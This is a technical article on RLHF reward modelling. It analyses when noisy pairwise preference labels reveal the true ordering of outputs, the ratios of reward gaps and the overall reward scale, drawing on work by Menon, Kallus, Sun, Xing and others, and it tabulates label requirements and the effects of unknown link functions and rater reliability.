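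The example depends on raters finding a gap of 1 (B against C) much easier to judge than a gap of 2 (A against C). If the error rate depends only on the gap, this can't happen, and the better of two outputs does at least as well as the other against every third output, so it also has the higher Borda count. The Bradley–Terry loss then recovers the true order even if the link isn't logistic, provided raters compare every pair equally often. If they compare some pairs much more often than others, a wrong link can still produce a wrong order.

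### From label agreement to correct orderings

With finite data, a model will miss the majority choice on some pairs. Let e be the amount by which its disagreement with the labels exceeds the lowest possible level. On a pair with rater error rate f, the correct ordering contradicts a share f of the labels and the wrong ordering contradicts 1 − f. Each misordered pair therefore adds 1 − 2f to the disagreement. If ρ is the highest error rate on any pair, every mistake adds at least 1 − 2ρ, and so

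$$\text{share of pairs misordered}\;\le\;\frac{e}{1-2\rho}.$$

Menon and colleagues prove this as a bound on regret, which is error above the lowest possible. If no gap is below 1, ρ is 27% and the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) is about 2.2. A model with one percentage point of excess disagreement then misorders at most 2.2% of pairs. If ρ is 45%, the limit is 10%.

Near-ties make this bound useless, because as the gap approaches zero, ρ approaches one half and the factor grows without limit. Menon and colleagues give a second bound that depends partly on the average of 1/(1 − 2f) instead of its maximum. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second bound doesn't help if the gaps follow a Gaussian distribution, because the average is infinite too.

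The bound breaks down because it counts every mistake equally, although mistakes on near-ties lose little reward. In the earlier case, where outputs' true rewards have a variance of 1 and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a model with one percentage point of excess disagreement could have misordered every pair with a gap below about 0.27, or 15% of all pairs. Always picking the output that model scored higher would lose only about 0.02 units of reward per comparison, while the average gap is 1.13. When the gap Δ is small, a mistake adds about Δ/2 to the disagreement and reduces reward by Δ, so the loss is about twice the excess. If the model instead made its mistakes on the widest gaps, the same excess would mean misordering about 1% of pairs and losing about 0.04 units per comparison.

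This reassurance depends on errors being common only where gaps are small. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. If raters split 51 to 49 on a pair with a hidden gap of 2, a model that prefers the worse output loses 2 units of reward.

### When the two labels flip at different rates

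Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, for any learning method and any number of noisy labels, there is a problem on which the method's expected error rate exceeds the best possible by at least ρ/16, where ρ is a cap on the sum of the two flip probabilities. This result seems to contradict the regret bound.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. For example, let ρ = 0.5. In the first situation, an item's clean label is positive with probability 2/3, positive labels flip 25% of the time, and negative ones never flip. The noisy label is then positive with probability 2/3 × 0.75 = 1/2. In the second, the clean label is positive with probability 1/3, negative labels flip 25% of the time, and positive ones never flip. The noisy label is again positive with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 1/2. The best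 guess about the clean label differs between the two situations, but no amount of noisy data can show which one is true. For this ρ, the bound is an excess error of about 3 percentage points.

The two results differ because Menon and colleagues assume that both labels of an item flip at the same rate, while Im and Grigas allow the rates to differ. Im and Grigas say that learning is possible when noise depends only on the item, but conclude that the general case requires either some clean labels or stronger assumptions about the data.

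Flip rates don't have to be equal in preference comparisons if each pair has a definite true order. The clean label is then certain, so only one of the two rates applies to a given pair. Suppose raters err 40% of the time when the first output is better and 10% of the time when the second is. The majority is still right on every pair. A pair becomes ambiguous only if a rate can exceed one half. If 40% of votes then go to the first output, it could be better with 60% of raters wrong, or worse with 40% wrong. Recovering the true order therefore again depends on whether most raters choose the better output. Unequal rates can still cause errors if the network can't tell apart pairs with opposite true orders, because the clean label is then uncertain given what the network can recognise.

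### The limits of "order consistency"

Sun and colleagues call the agreement between a reward model's ordering and the raters' choices "order consistency", and derive from it a lower bound on the share of pairs the model orders correctly. Suppose the agreement is at least 1 − δε, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 3/20. Suppose also that, on all but a share κ of pairs, the raters' accuracy meets a threshold that depends on ε. Then the model orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly.

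Since δε is below 0.15, the guarantee requires more than 85% agreement. Agreement just above 85% guarantees nothing, because ε is then close to 0.15 and δ is close to 1, which makes the guaranteed share of correctly ordered pairs negative. Guaranteeing that half of the pairs are in the right order, which random guessing would achieve on average, is easiest with ε = 1/16 and δ = 1/4. The model then has to agree with 98.4% of the labels, and the raters have to be at least 96.6% accurate on every pair.

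Noise that depends on the gap usually makes such agreement impossible. No model can agree with the labels more often than the average share of raters in the majority. In the Gaussian example, this ceiling is the raters' average accuracy, which is only 88.3% even at β²s² = 10.

We can also estimate the ceiling from how often raters agree with each other. Two independent raters agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals ½ + ½(2p − 1)². InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so the average of (2p − 1)² was about 0.452. The average of |2p − 1| can't be more than the square root of this, 0.672. The share of raters who prefer the more popular output in a pair was therefore at most (1 + 0.672)/2, or 83.6%, on average. If the contractors' choices were independent, no reward model could have reached 85% agreement with them, whatever the mix of reward gaps.

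Comparing the model's agreement with this ceiling is more useful than comparing it with 100%. If raters usually choose the better output, a model that reaches the ceiling orders every pair correctly, apart from exact ties. If it falls short by e, we can use the argument from excess disagreement to limit how much reward its mistakes can lose. But the ceiling is hard to estimate. Agreement of 72.6% between raters is compatible with any ceiling from 72.6% to 83.6%, so a model with 72% agreement could be anywhere from 0.6 to 11.6 points below it. More raters per pair would narrow the range. A developer who only wants to compare two reward models doesn't need to know the ceiling and can test both on the same fresh labels. The ceiling is the same for both, so the model with the higher agreement has less excess disagreement, apart from sampling error.

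Most of the experiments by Sun and colleagues also fall outside the range of their guarantee. They trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels with error rates between 5% and 38%, which puts the ceiling between 95% and 62%. Some were Bradley–Terry models, and others were classifiers trained to predict from one output alone whether it had won its comparison. They then used each model to pick the best of 500 outputs. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance dropped less as errors became more common. More than one training objective can therefore produce a good order, and the best choice may depend on how noisy the labels are.

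### How many labels a near-tie needs

The last of the four assumptions, that there are enough data, becomes expensive for close pairs. Suppose we know that the gap is either +δ or −δ and want to find out which, with at most a probability α of being wrong in either case. Xing proves that this takes at least

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{(\beta\delta)^2}$$

labels, where β is the raters' reliability. The proof measures how different the labels look in the two cases, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. For one label the divergence is βδ tanh(βδ/2), which is at most (βδ)²/2, and for n independent labels it is n times as large. A test with error probability α needs a total divergence of at least 2(1 − 2α)², which gives the formula.

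The table uses β = 1 and α = 5%. Its last column shows the number of labels needed for a simple majority vote to be wrong at most 5% of the time.

| Reward gap δ | Raters who choose the better output | Minimum number of labels | Labels for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 81 | about 270 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 8,100 | about 27,000 |

These numbers apply to one pair judged in isolation. If the preference in many pairs depends on the same feature, a reward model can combine their labels, but it still needs that many labels in total to learn whether the feature makes an output better or worse.

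If errors depend only on the gap, it is rarely worth collecting enough labels to settle the closest pairs. Settling a gap of 0.02 takes 100 times as many labels as settling a gap of 0.2, and a mistake loses a tenth as much reward, so each label prevents about a thousandth as much loss. However, the number of labels depends only on the product βδ, so settling a gap of 1 with raters whose β is 0.02 also takes at least 8,100 labels, and a mistake there loses 50 times as much reward as at a gap of 0.02.

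## Recovering reward differences when the link function is unknown

Knowing the true order of several outputs is enough to pick the best one, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much their rewards differ. The standard RLHF objective favours outputs with high reward and penalises departures from the original language model. At its optimum, the model produces each output with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three outputs are equally likely under the original model and τ = 1. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the trained model produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If their rewards are 0, 1.9 and 2, it produces them 7%, 44% and 49% of the time, although the order is the same.

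Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of a choice give the reward gap Δ directly. Suppose instead that we know only that the choice probability is p = F(Δ), where the link function F is the same for every comparison, increasing, and symmetric, so that F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ). The logistic and Gaussian links both meet these conditions. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) calls choice probabilities of this form Fechnerian.

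### What isolated pairs reveal

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer C to D. Since the link F is increasing, the reward gap between C and D must be larger, but we can't tell by how much. With a logistic link, it is 2.1 times as large. If we cube every gap and replace F with a link that takes the cube root before applying F, all the probabilities stay the same, but the ratio becomes 9.1. The same is true of any increasing function m with m(−Δ) = −m(Δ), though the new ratio depends on m. More labels don't help, because both versions predict the same label probabilities.

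Raters' errors provide what little information we have about the size of reward gaps. If raters always chose the better output, every choice probability would be 0 or 1, and a tiny gap would look the same as a huge one. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) makes this point about a general model of choice, where the function whose differences govern choice probabilities does not matter when all rankings are deterministic.

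We can recover more if we assume a distribution for the gaps. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that fixing this distribution identifies the gaps up to a common factor. For example, if the gaps follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the pair whose preference probability exceeds that of 84% of pairs has a gap of one standard deviation, and the pair that exceeds 97.7% has a gap of two. But we can't confirm the assumption from choices on isolated pairs, since a suitable remapping would give the gaps almost any other distribution.

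### How chains of comparisons measure gaps

Suppose raters compare three outputs to the same prompt with one another. The gaps then have to add up:

$$\Delta_{13}=\Delta_{12}+\Delta_{23}.$$

Cubing no longer works. Gaps of 1, 1 and 2 would become 1, 1 and 8, and no three rewards have those differences.

The simplest useful case is p₁₂ = p₂₃ = 0.73. Equal probabilities mean equal gaps whatever F is, so Δ₁₃ is exactly twice Δ₁₂. Suppose 85% of raters then prefer output 1 to output 3. A logistic link predicts 88%, so it is wrong here. We also learn that an 85% majority on any pair of outputs means twice the gap of a 73% majority.

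Unequal steps are less informative. Let p₁₂ = 0.6, p₂₃ = 0.7 and p₁₃ = 0.8. The gap Δ₂₃ is larger than Δ₁₂, but the ratio Δ₂₃/Δ₁₂ can be anything above 1. For example, an increasing link can give these three probabilities at gaps of 1, 1.1 and 2.1, or at gaps of 1, 10 and 11.

We could rule out most of these links by assuming that F never gets steeper as the gap widens, which is true if the noise has a single peak at zero. In this example, the assumption also fixes the ratio of Δ₂₃ to Δ₁₂. Moving from a gap of zero to Δ₁₂ raises the probability by 10 percentage points, and so does moving from Δ₂₃ to Δ₁₃, which is a step of the same length. If F never steepens, it must be a straight line from zero to Δ₁₃. The rise from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore also takes a step of length Δ₁₂, so Δ₂₃ is twice Δ₁₂. If p₁₃ were instead 0.78, which is closer to what the logistic and Gaussian links predict, the ratio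 could be anywhere from 2 to 2.25.

Without such an assumption, we need more outputs. If each output in a series beats the next with probability 0.55, all the steps between them have the same length, so the series can serve as a ruler. If Δ₁₂ is between two and three steps long and Δ₂₃ is between four and five, their ratio is between 4/3 and 5/2. With steps a tenth as long, the measurements might be 20 to 21 and 42 to 43, which puts the ratio between 2 and 2.15. Making this finer ruler would take a very large number of labels. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the better output wins each small step only 50.5% of the time, and it takes about 40,000 labels on a single step before that half-point lead over chance equals two standard errors.

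If the data are rich enough to provide steps of every size, any remapping m of the gaps has to satisfy

$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v)$$

for all gaps u and v in the range. This is Cauchy's functional equation. It implies that m(2u) = 2m(u), and similarly that m multiplies through any fraction. Since m is also increasing, it can't jump between fractions, so m(u) = au for some positive number a. The ratios of gaps are therefore identified, and only a common factor remains free, which is the scale of reward.

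### Weak, strong and strict utility

Economists and psychologists knew this argument long before RLHF. For much of the twentieth century, the orthodox view in economics was that choices reveal only the order of a person's utilities. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) contrast this view with the philosopher Patrick Suppes's work, including that on random choice, and cautiously defend the idea that utility differences can be measured from choices.

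*Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (Debreu, 1958) gives two conditions under which choice probabilities reveal how utility differences compare. The first is that, for any four options, if p_ab is at least p_cd, then p_ac must be at least p_bd. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to D, then the share who prefer A to C must be at least the share who prefer B to D. This holds whenever p = F(Δ) with F increasing, because r_a − r_b ≥ r_c − r_d rearranges to r_a − r_c ≥ r_b − r_d. When real choices violate the condition, no increasing F can fit them. The second condition is that whenever two options beat a third with different probabilities, some option beats it with any probability in between. This allows differences to be measured in fine steps. Under both conditions, utility is unique up to an added constant and a common factor.

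In a survey published in 1965, Luce and Suppes distinguished several classes of model by how much the probabilities depend on utility.

| Model | Condition | What the probabilities identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | p₁₂ > ½ exactly when r₁ > r₂ | The true order |
| Strong utility | p₁₂ ≥ p₃₄ exactly when r₁ − r₂ ≥ r₃ − r₄ | Which gap is larger, and with rich chains the ratios of gaps |
| Strict utility | p₁₂ = v₁/(v₁ + v₂) for positive strengths v | The ratios of gaps in log v, without any chains |

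Strict utility is the Bradley–Terry model, with log v as the reward. The Thurstone model satisfies strong utility but not strict utility. Xing's example, in which 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, satisfies only weak utility. Since A is better than B, the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between B and C, so strong utility would require more than 88% of raters to prefer A to C.

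Even under strong utility, p₁₂ and p₂₃ alone don't determine p₁₃. If both are 0.73, p₁₃ could be anything above 0.73. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derive a formula that predicts p₁₃ exactly if we also know how long people took to make the first two comparisons.

### Kallus's theorem

Kallus applies the additivity argument to language models, with the aim of finding the best policy (a model's probabilities for each output) instead of the reward itself. The formula for the optimal policy π* connects the two. Write π₀ for the original model's probabilities, and let h be the logarithm of π*/π₀. Then

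$$h(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}-c(x),$$

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. For two outputs to the same prompt, c(x) cancels and the difference in h is Δ/τ. The preference probability is therefore an increasing function of the difference in h, and since the link is unknown anyway, τ can disappear into it. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because everything about the prompt and the two outputs affects the choice through one number.

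A learner can find the best policy without knowing the scale of h. Kallus sets a fixed limit on the average divergence between the trained model and the original. If the learner returns 3h instead of h, adjusting τ until the policy meets this limit gives the same policy. The learner therefore only has to recover the ratios of reward gaps.

The theorem that makes this possible has several conditions:

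1. The same link applies to every comparison. (If the link can vary between comparisons, choices generally determine little more than the order.)
2. The class of policies that the learner searches contains the optimal one.
3. The differences in h are bounded, and the comparisons cover every pair of outputs that the original model could produce. Drawing both outputs independently from that model is enough for coverage.
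4. Take any candidate policy in the class, any difference u within its range, and any small difference v such that u + v is also within the range. Some prompt must then have three outputs whose successive differences under that candidate are u and v, and all three pairs must be possible in the data.

Suppose these conditions hold and the true differences in h are an increasing function m of a candidate's differences. By the triples in the last condition, m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) for small v. Any larger step is a sum of small ones, so m is linear, and the candidate gives the optimal policy once τ is adjusted. Kallus notes that this needs at least three possible outputs per prompt. With two, we only know that m(−u) = −m(u), which the cube also satisfies.

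The condition on triples is demanding because it applies to every candidate, including wrong ones. A class whose members give outputs only whole-number scores fails it, however many comparisons there are, because no triple has a step of one half. Kallus also assumes a finite set of outputs, so the continuous range of steps must come from variety among prompts. Steps from different prompts can be combined only because the link is the same for all prompts.

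### How many labels it takes to tell links apart

Even when the link is identified, the differences between plausible links can be small. Suppose several outputs are equally spaced in reward, and raters prefer each to the next 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 under the logistic link. The table shows how often raters would prefer the first output to the last under the logistic and Gaussian links. Its last column gives the number of labels on that pair at which the two predictions differ by two standard errors, assuming the 73.1% is known exactly.

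| Steps between the ends | Logistic | Gaussian | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% | about 4,000 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | about 800 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | about 570 |

If we also have to estimate the two single steps, the shortest chain requires about 8,300 labels on each of its three pairs, or about 25,000 in total. Longer chains seem to require fewer labels, but they depend on very rare errors, which may have causes unrelated to the reward gap. Suppose raters with Gaussian noise also choose at random 2% of the time, and still prefer each output to the next 73.1% of the time overall. The predicted preference rate across four steps then falls from 99.3% to 98.4%, which is close to the logistic prediction.

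Confusing the logistic and Gaussian links has little effect on relative reward gaps when majorities are moderate. The gap implied by a 90% majority is 5.4 times the gap implied by a 60% majority under the logistic link, and 5.1 times under the Gaussian. For a 99% majority the multiples are 11.3 and 9.2, so the choice of link matters more for lopsided comparisons. Other links can differ from the logistic much more than the Gaussian does.

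### Datasets with one pair per prompt

In most real datasets, raters never complete a chain of comparisons. Each HelpSteer3-Preference sample, for example, has only two outputs, so there is no third to link them to. The theorem's conditions may still hold, because they concern which pairs could occur, and the language model that wrote the two outputs could have written a third. But raters never compared a third output with the other two, so additivity can affect the result only through how the network generalizes across prompts.

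Suppose that on some prompts the two answers differ only in accuracy, and 73% of raters choose the accurate one. On others they differ only in length, and 73% choose the shorter one. In a third group, one answer is both more accurate and shorter, and 94% choose it. If the contributions of accuracy and brevity to reward simply add, the gap in the third group is twice the gap in either of the others. A logistic link would then give 88%, so the link must be steeper than the logistic at wide gaps. Alternatively, the link could be logistic and raters could value brevity more when an answer is accurate, making the gap in the third group 2.8 times the others. A network flexible enough to represent both explanations can fit the labels equally well with either.

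If the network could give any score to any output, and no output appeared in two comparisons, we could cube every gap without contradicting any label, as with isolated pairs. In practice, the network has to score many texts with the same parameters, which may well be enough to rule this out. But that is an assumption about rewards and networks, and we can't confirm it from the comparisons.

Collecting several outputs per prompt would reduce this dependence. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least four outputs per prompt, and four outputs contain four chains of three. But when one contractor ranks them, each pair gets only one label, so a developer still has to combine labels across prompts to estimate the probabilities. A more direct test would have many raters judge all three pairs in each of a few chains.

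### Learning without choosing a link

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy by maximising the likelihood of the raters' choices under a logistic link. Kallus proposes three learners that don't fix the link in advance. All three calculate the difference in h between the two outputs in each comparison, but use it differently.

The profiled learner finds the best link for each candidate policy. It sorts the comparisons by their difference in h and fits the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed choices most likely. If the sorted labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means that the rater chose the first output, the second and third labels are out of order. The fit replaces both with their average, giving 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. The learner then selects the candidate whose best curve gives the labels the highest likelihood. In practice, it alternates between fitting the curve and improving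 the policy. An older algorithm, the Isotron, works in much the same way, and Menon and colleagues prove that it can learn from labels with boundary-consistent noise when the index is a weighted sum of the item's features. Kallus proves that the profiled learner reaches the optimal policy with unlimited data, but gives no convergence rate. Kallus also describes the learner's loss surface as rough.

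The orthogonalised learner estimates a smooth curve instead, by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar differences in h. A small error e in the curve causes a policy error of only order e². But the averaged curve doesn't have to be increasing, so the learner can't distinguish a policy from its exact opposite. After training, Kallus checks whether the differences in h correlate positively with the labels, and reverses the differences if they don't.

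Without estimating a curve, the ranking learner takes one comparison in which the rater chose the first output and another in which the rater chose the second, and checks whether the difference in h is larger in the former. Because F is increasing, no other differences pass this check more often than the true ones. The check uses information about the size of gaps, which the learner would lose if it only checked whether each label matched the sign of the difference. Menon and colleagues prove a related result, that boundary-consistent noise preserves the order of items by their clean probabilities, so a model that ranks well by this measure on noisy labels also ranks well on clean ones.

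Gradient descent can't optimise the check directly because its result is yes or no, so Kallus replaces it with a smooth loss. Let s be the chosen output's h minus the rejected output's. DPO uses the loss log(1 + e^(−s)) for each comparison, while the ranking learner uses log(1 + e^(−(s_i + s_j))) for every pair of comparisons i and j in a batch. This partly reintroduces the logistic link. Let t be the first output's h minus the second's. If the link is logistic and exactly one of two comparisons goes to its first output, the probability that it is comparison i is σ(t_i − t_j). The smooth loss uses the same formula. Kallus's guarantee for the ranking learner applies to the exact check, not to the smooth loss.

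The error bounds also shrink at different rates. In an example with a fairly complex policy class, Kallus's bound falls with the number of labels n roughly as n^(−1/4) for the orthogonalised learner and n^(−1/12) for the ranking learner. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels for the orthogonalised learner and about 4,000 times as many for the ranking learner. These are upper limits on the error, so the two learners may differ less in practice.

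None of the guarantees applies when the policy class does not contain the optimal policy. In that case, Kallus expects each learner to approach the policy that best fits the choices by that learner's criterion. These policies may differ, and a better fit to the choices does not guarantee higher reward.

### The experiments

Kallus tested the learners on simulated raters with a known link, which mixes two shifted logistic curves:

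$$F(u)=\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big).$$

The link behaves as if half the raters added s to the first output's reward and the other half added s to the second's. At s = 0 the link is logistic. At s = 1.5, the largest shift in the experiment, raters choose almost at random until the reward gap is fairly wide.

| Reward gap | Better output chosen, s = 0 | Better output chosen, s = 1.5 |
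|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 51% |
| 1 | 98% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 75% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94% |

Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the last column would suggest that a gap of 2 is more than 11 times as large as a gap of 1. F also steepens in this column, so assuming that it never does is not a safe substitute for rich chains.

In the synthetic experiment, each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers, and there were 10 possible outputs, all equally likely under the original policy. A randomly chosen neural network with two hidden layers defined the true rewards. The learners trained networks of the same design on 1,000 comparisons. Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times and measured average reward at a divergence budget of 0.2. All the methods did well at s = 0. As s grew, the performance of DPO and the ranking learner declined, though the ranking learner's declined less at small shifts.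 The profiled learner got less reward, but its performance stayed roughly level. The orthogonalised learner did best at every shift. Because the learners had the same architecture as the network that defined the rewards, their class was sure to contain the optimal policy, which is not guaranteed for human preferences.

The other experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, after light fine-tuning on the UltraFeedback dataset. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the true reward, rescaled the gaps to a standard deviation of 1, and simulated choices using the same family of links without the factor of 4. The pattern was similar to that in the first experiment. The methods performed about equally with a logistic link, and DPO fell behind as the shift grew. But this time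 the ranking learner was the most stable of the new methods, while the profiled and orthogonalised learners were noisy. Both of those learners used a curve that was 5% logistic to keep training stable.

Kallus advises reading this experiment qualitatively because it is small. It had four repetitions, and the evaluation used 64 prompts from the same set as the training comparisons. Each run had 100 steps of four comparisons, so the policy took gradient steps on at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons.

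The Qwen3 experiment tests the case of one pair per prompt, and the learners' advantage over DPO suggests that shared structure across prompts can partly make up for missing chains. However, a policy can earn more reward by ordering more outputs correctly, even if the ratios of gaps are wrong. Kallus had the true gaps for all 5,000 pairs, so plotting them against the learned differences would have tested the ratios more directly. A straight line through zero would mean that the learner had recovered the ratios, while a curve would mean that it had recovered only which gaps were larger.

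## The scale of reward and the reliability of raters

Even rich chains of comparisons recover reward gaps only up to a common factor. Knowing that the link is logistic doesn't settle the factor, because a narrow majority has two possible causes: the outputs may be close in value, or the raters may be unreliable. With the reliability β included, the preference probability is

$$p=\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

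Careful raters with β = 2 facing a reward gap of 0.5 choose the better output 73% of the time, as do careless raters with β = 0.5 facing a gap of 2.

### Only the product is identified

The log odds of a choice are βΔ, so preference probabilities identify the product and neither of its factors. Xing shows this with Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the labels change when the unknown quantities change. If Δ and β are both unknown, the information in one label is

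$$\mathcal{I}_{(\Delta,\beta)}=p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}\beta^2&\beta\Delta\\ \beta\Delta&\Delta^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is β²Δ² − (βΔ)² = 0, so the matrix has rank one, but it would need rank two for the labels to determine both β and Δ. Raising Δ by 1% and lowering β by 1% barely changes the label probabilities. Collecting a thousand labels on the same pair multiplies the matrix by a thousand but leaves its rank at one. More pairs don't help either if β is the same for all of them, since doubling every gap and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

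Developers usually train with β set to 1. This choice of unit means the scores estimate βr instead of r. It is mostly harmless for a single reward model, but it matters when a developer adds the scores of two models. Suppose the raters behind a helpfulness model had β = 2 and those behind a harmlessness model had β = 0.5. One unit of true helpfulness would then count four times as much in the sum as one unit of true harmlessness. Finding the unit requires data other than the raters' choices, such as response times or stated amounts of money.

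Reliability also differs between people. In the tilted-bar experiment, the researchers set the gaps themselves, so Xing could estimate each participant's β directly. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If two people judge the same pairs, the ratio of their log odds gives the ratio of their reliabilities, but still not the value of either. If they judge different pairs, a developer can't tell whether one rater is less reliable or was given pairs with smaller gaps.

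Pooling labels from raters of different reliability also distorts the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Suppose half the labels come from a rater with β = 0.45 and half from one with β = 2.70. At a gap of 1, 77% of the labels favour the better output, and at a gap of 3, 90% do. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these shares into gaps of 1.23 and 2.16, so the wider gap appears 1.8 times as large as the narrower one instead of three times.

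### What errors reveal about size

Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy logistic choices between sequences of actions, whose rewards add up, determine the whole reward function except for the reward of steps that can't occur. This includes the scale because they treat β as given, and anyone who knows β can divide the log odds by it to get the difference in reward. Their result is therefore consistent with the claim that scale is not identified when β is unknown.

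More surprisingly, they find that noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. As with isolated pairs, the information about the size of reward differences comes from raters' mistakes. Noiseless choices don't determine the scale of reward in any environment they consider, and in some environments those choices reveal little beyond the preference order.

Raters can therefore be too reliable for measuring gaps. For the table, we assume that we know β and estimate a gap of 1 from 1,000 labels on one pair.

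| β | Better output chosen | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.07 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 99.995% | Usually no finite estimate |

Estimates are most precise when raters are right about 92% of the time. With β = 10, all 1,000 labels agree in 96% of cases, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite. Because only the product βΔ matters, the last column also gives the relative error for raters with β = 1 and gaps of 0.5, 1, 2.4, 5 and 10.

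We can learn about the size of the reward gap from a rater's mistake only if we know it is a mistake. When we don't know which output is better, a single label gives almost no information about the size of the gap. In the tilted-bar data, Xing found that one choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target and 0.0001 bits about how much closer. A reward model trained on one label per pair can therefore learn about the size of the gaps only if it can pool similar pairs.

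Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If raters erred on 10% of comparisons regardless of the reward gap, every pair would show a 90% majority, and no one could infer the size of the gap from the raters' mistakes.

### Near-unanimous choices

As p approaches 0 or 1, the log odds grow without limit. A small error in the probability then becomes a large error in the gap. The factor that converts one into the other is the slope of the log odds,

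$$\frac{d}{dp}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)},$$

which is 4 at p = 50%, 11 at 90%, 101 at 99% and about 1,000 at 99.9%. It appears in the bound that Sun and colleagues prove for reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They conclude that raters should compare outputs that are relatively close in reward.

That advice keeps the absolute error small. But a developer who wants to know whether one gap is twice another needs a small relative error, and the table shows that relative error is smallest at moderate gaps. With β = 1 and 1,000 labels, a gap of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is more than half the gap.

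Errors at the extremes also spread to other comparisons. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three outputs. Suppose 99% of raters prefer A to C and 98% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that 67% prefer A to B. Now suppose that two reward models both learn the 98% correctly, but one learns 99.99% for A against C and the other learns 98.01%. Each is within one percentage point of the data. Yet the first predicts that 99.5% of raters prefer A to B, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

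Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the prediction for A against B can be arbitrarily sensitive to the other two probabilities under any smooth, symmetric link that rises from 0 to 1, not just the logistic curve. Their formula for the Bradley–Terry model implies that, if the two input probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prediction would change more than twice as fast as a given input in 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. These cases would be more common in datasets where one answer is usually far worse than the other.

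The problem in this example can change the order of the outputs as well as the size of the gaps between them. If the second model had learned 97.9% for A against C, it would have ranked B above A, although the data imply the opposite. When raters never compare two outputs directly, the order the model learns for them can depend on how accurately it measures two very wide gaps.

### Which uses need order, differences or scale

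Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs to a prompt, so it depends only on how the reward model ranks them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model depends on the sizes of reward differences, because the optimal policy weights each output by e^(r/τ). If two outputs are equally likely under the original model and τ = 1, a reward gap Δ of 1 gives a split of 73% to 27%, and a gap of 2 gives 88% to 12%. Bradley–Terry raters would choose between the outputs in the same proportions, because both formulas are σ(Δ) in this case. If the reward model has learned βr, where β is lower for less reliable raters, the policy produces the better output with probability σ(βΔ/τ).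 At a fixed τ, less reliable raters therefore lead to a policy that improves less.

A developer can correct this without knowing β, by adjusting τ or by fixing the average divergence from the original model, as Kallus does. Either method compensates for a single factor common to all the scores. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a matching result for ranking whole language models by total reward. Two reward functions rank all possible models alike exactly when they differ only by one positive factor, shared across prompts, and a constant for each prompt.

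Neither method helps if the factor varies between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely outputs with a true gap of 1. Raters know the subject of the first prompt well, so β = 2 there, but β = 0.5 on the second. The learned gaps are 2 and 0.5. With τ = 1 and the true rewards, the policy would produce the better output 73% of the time on both prompts. If the developer uses the learned scores and adjusts τ to keep the same average divergence, the policy produces it 81% of the time on the first prompt and 59% on the second. The average gain in reward over the original model is about 14% smaller than with the true rewards. Comparisons within each prompt can't reveal the error, because raters with β = 1 and a true gap of 2 would give the same pattern of labels as the raters on the first prompt.

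Some developers also want to reject any answer that scores below a single cut-off, whatever the prompt. *WildReward* (2026) mentions this use and says that scores comparable across prompts also help stabilise reinforcement learning. The per-prompt constant is no longer harmless with a cut-off, because adding 5 to every score for one prompt could let all its bad answers through.

| Use | What the scores must get right | Effect of one common factor |
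|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Order within each prompt | None |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed τ | Gaps, including their scale | Changes the policy |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed divergence limit | Ratios of gaps, within and between prompts | None |
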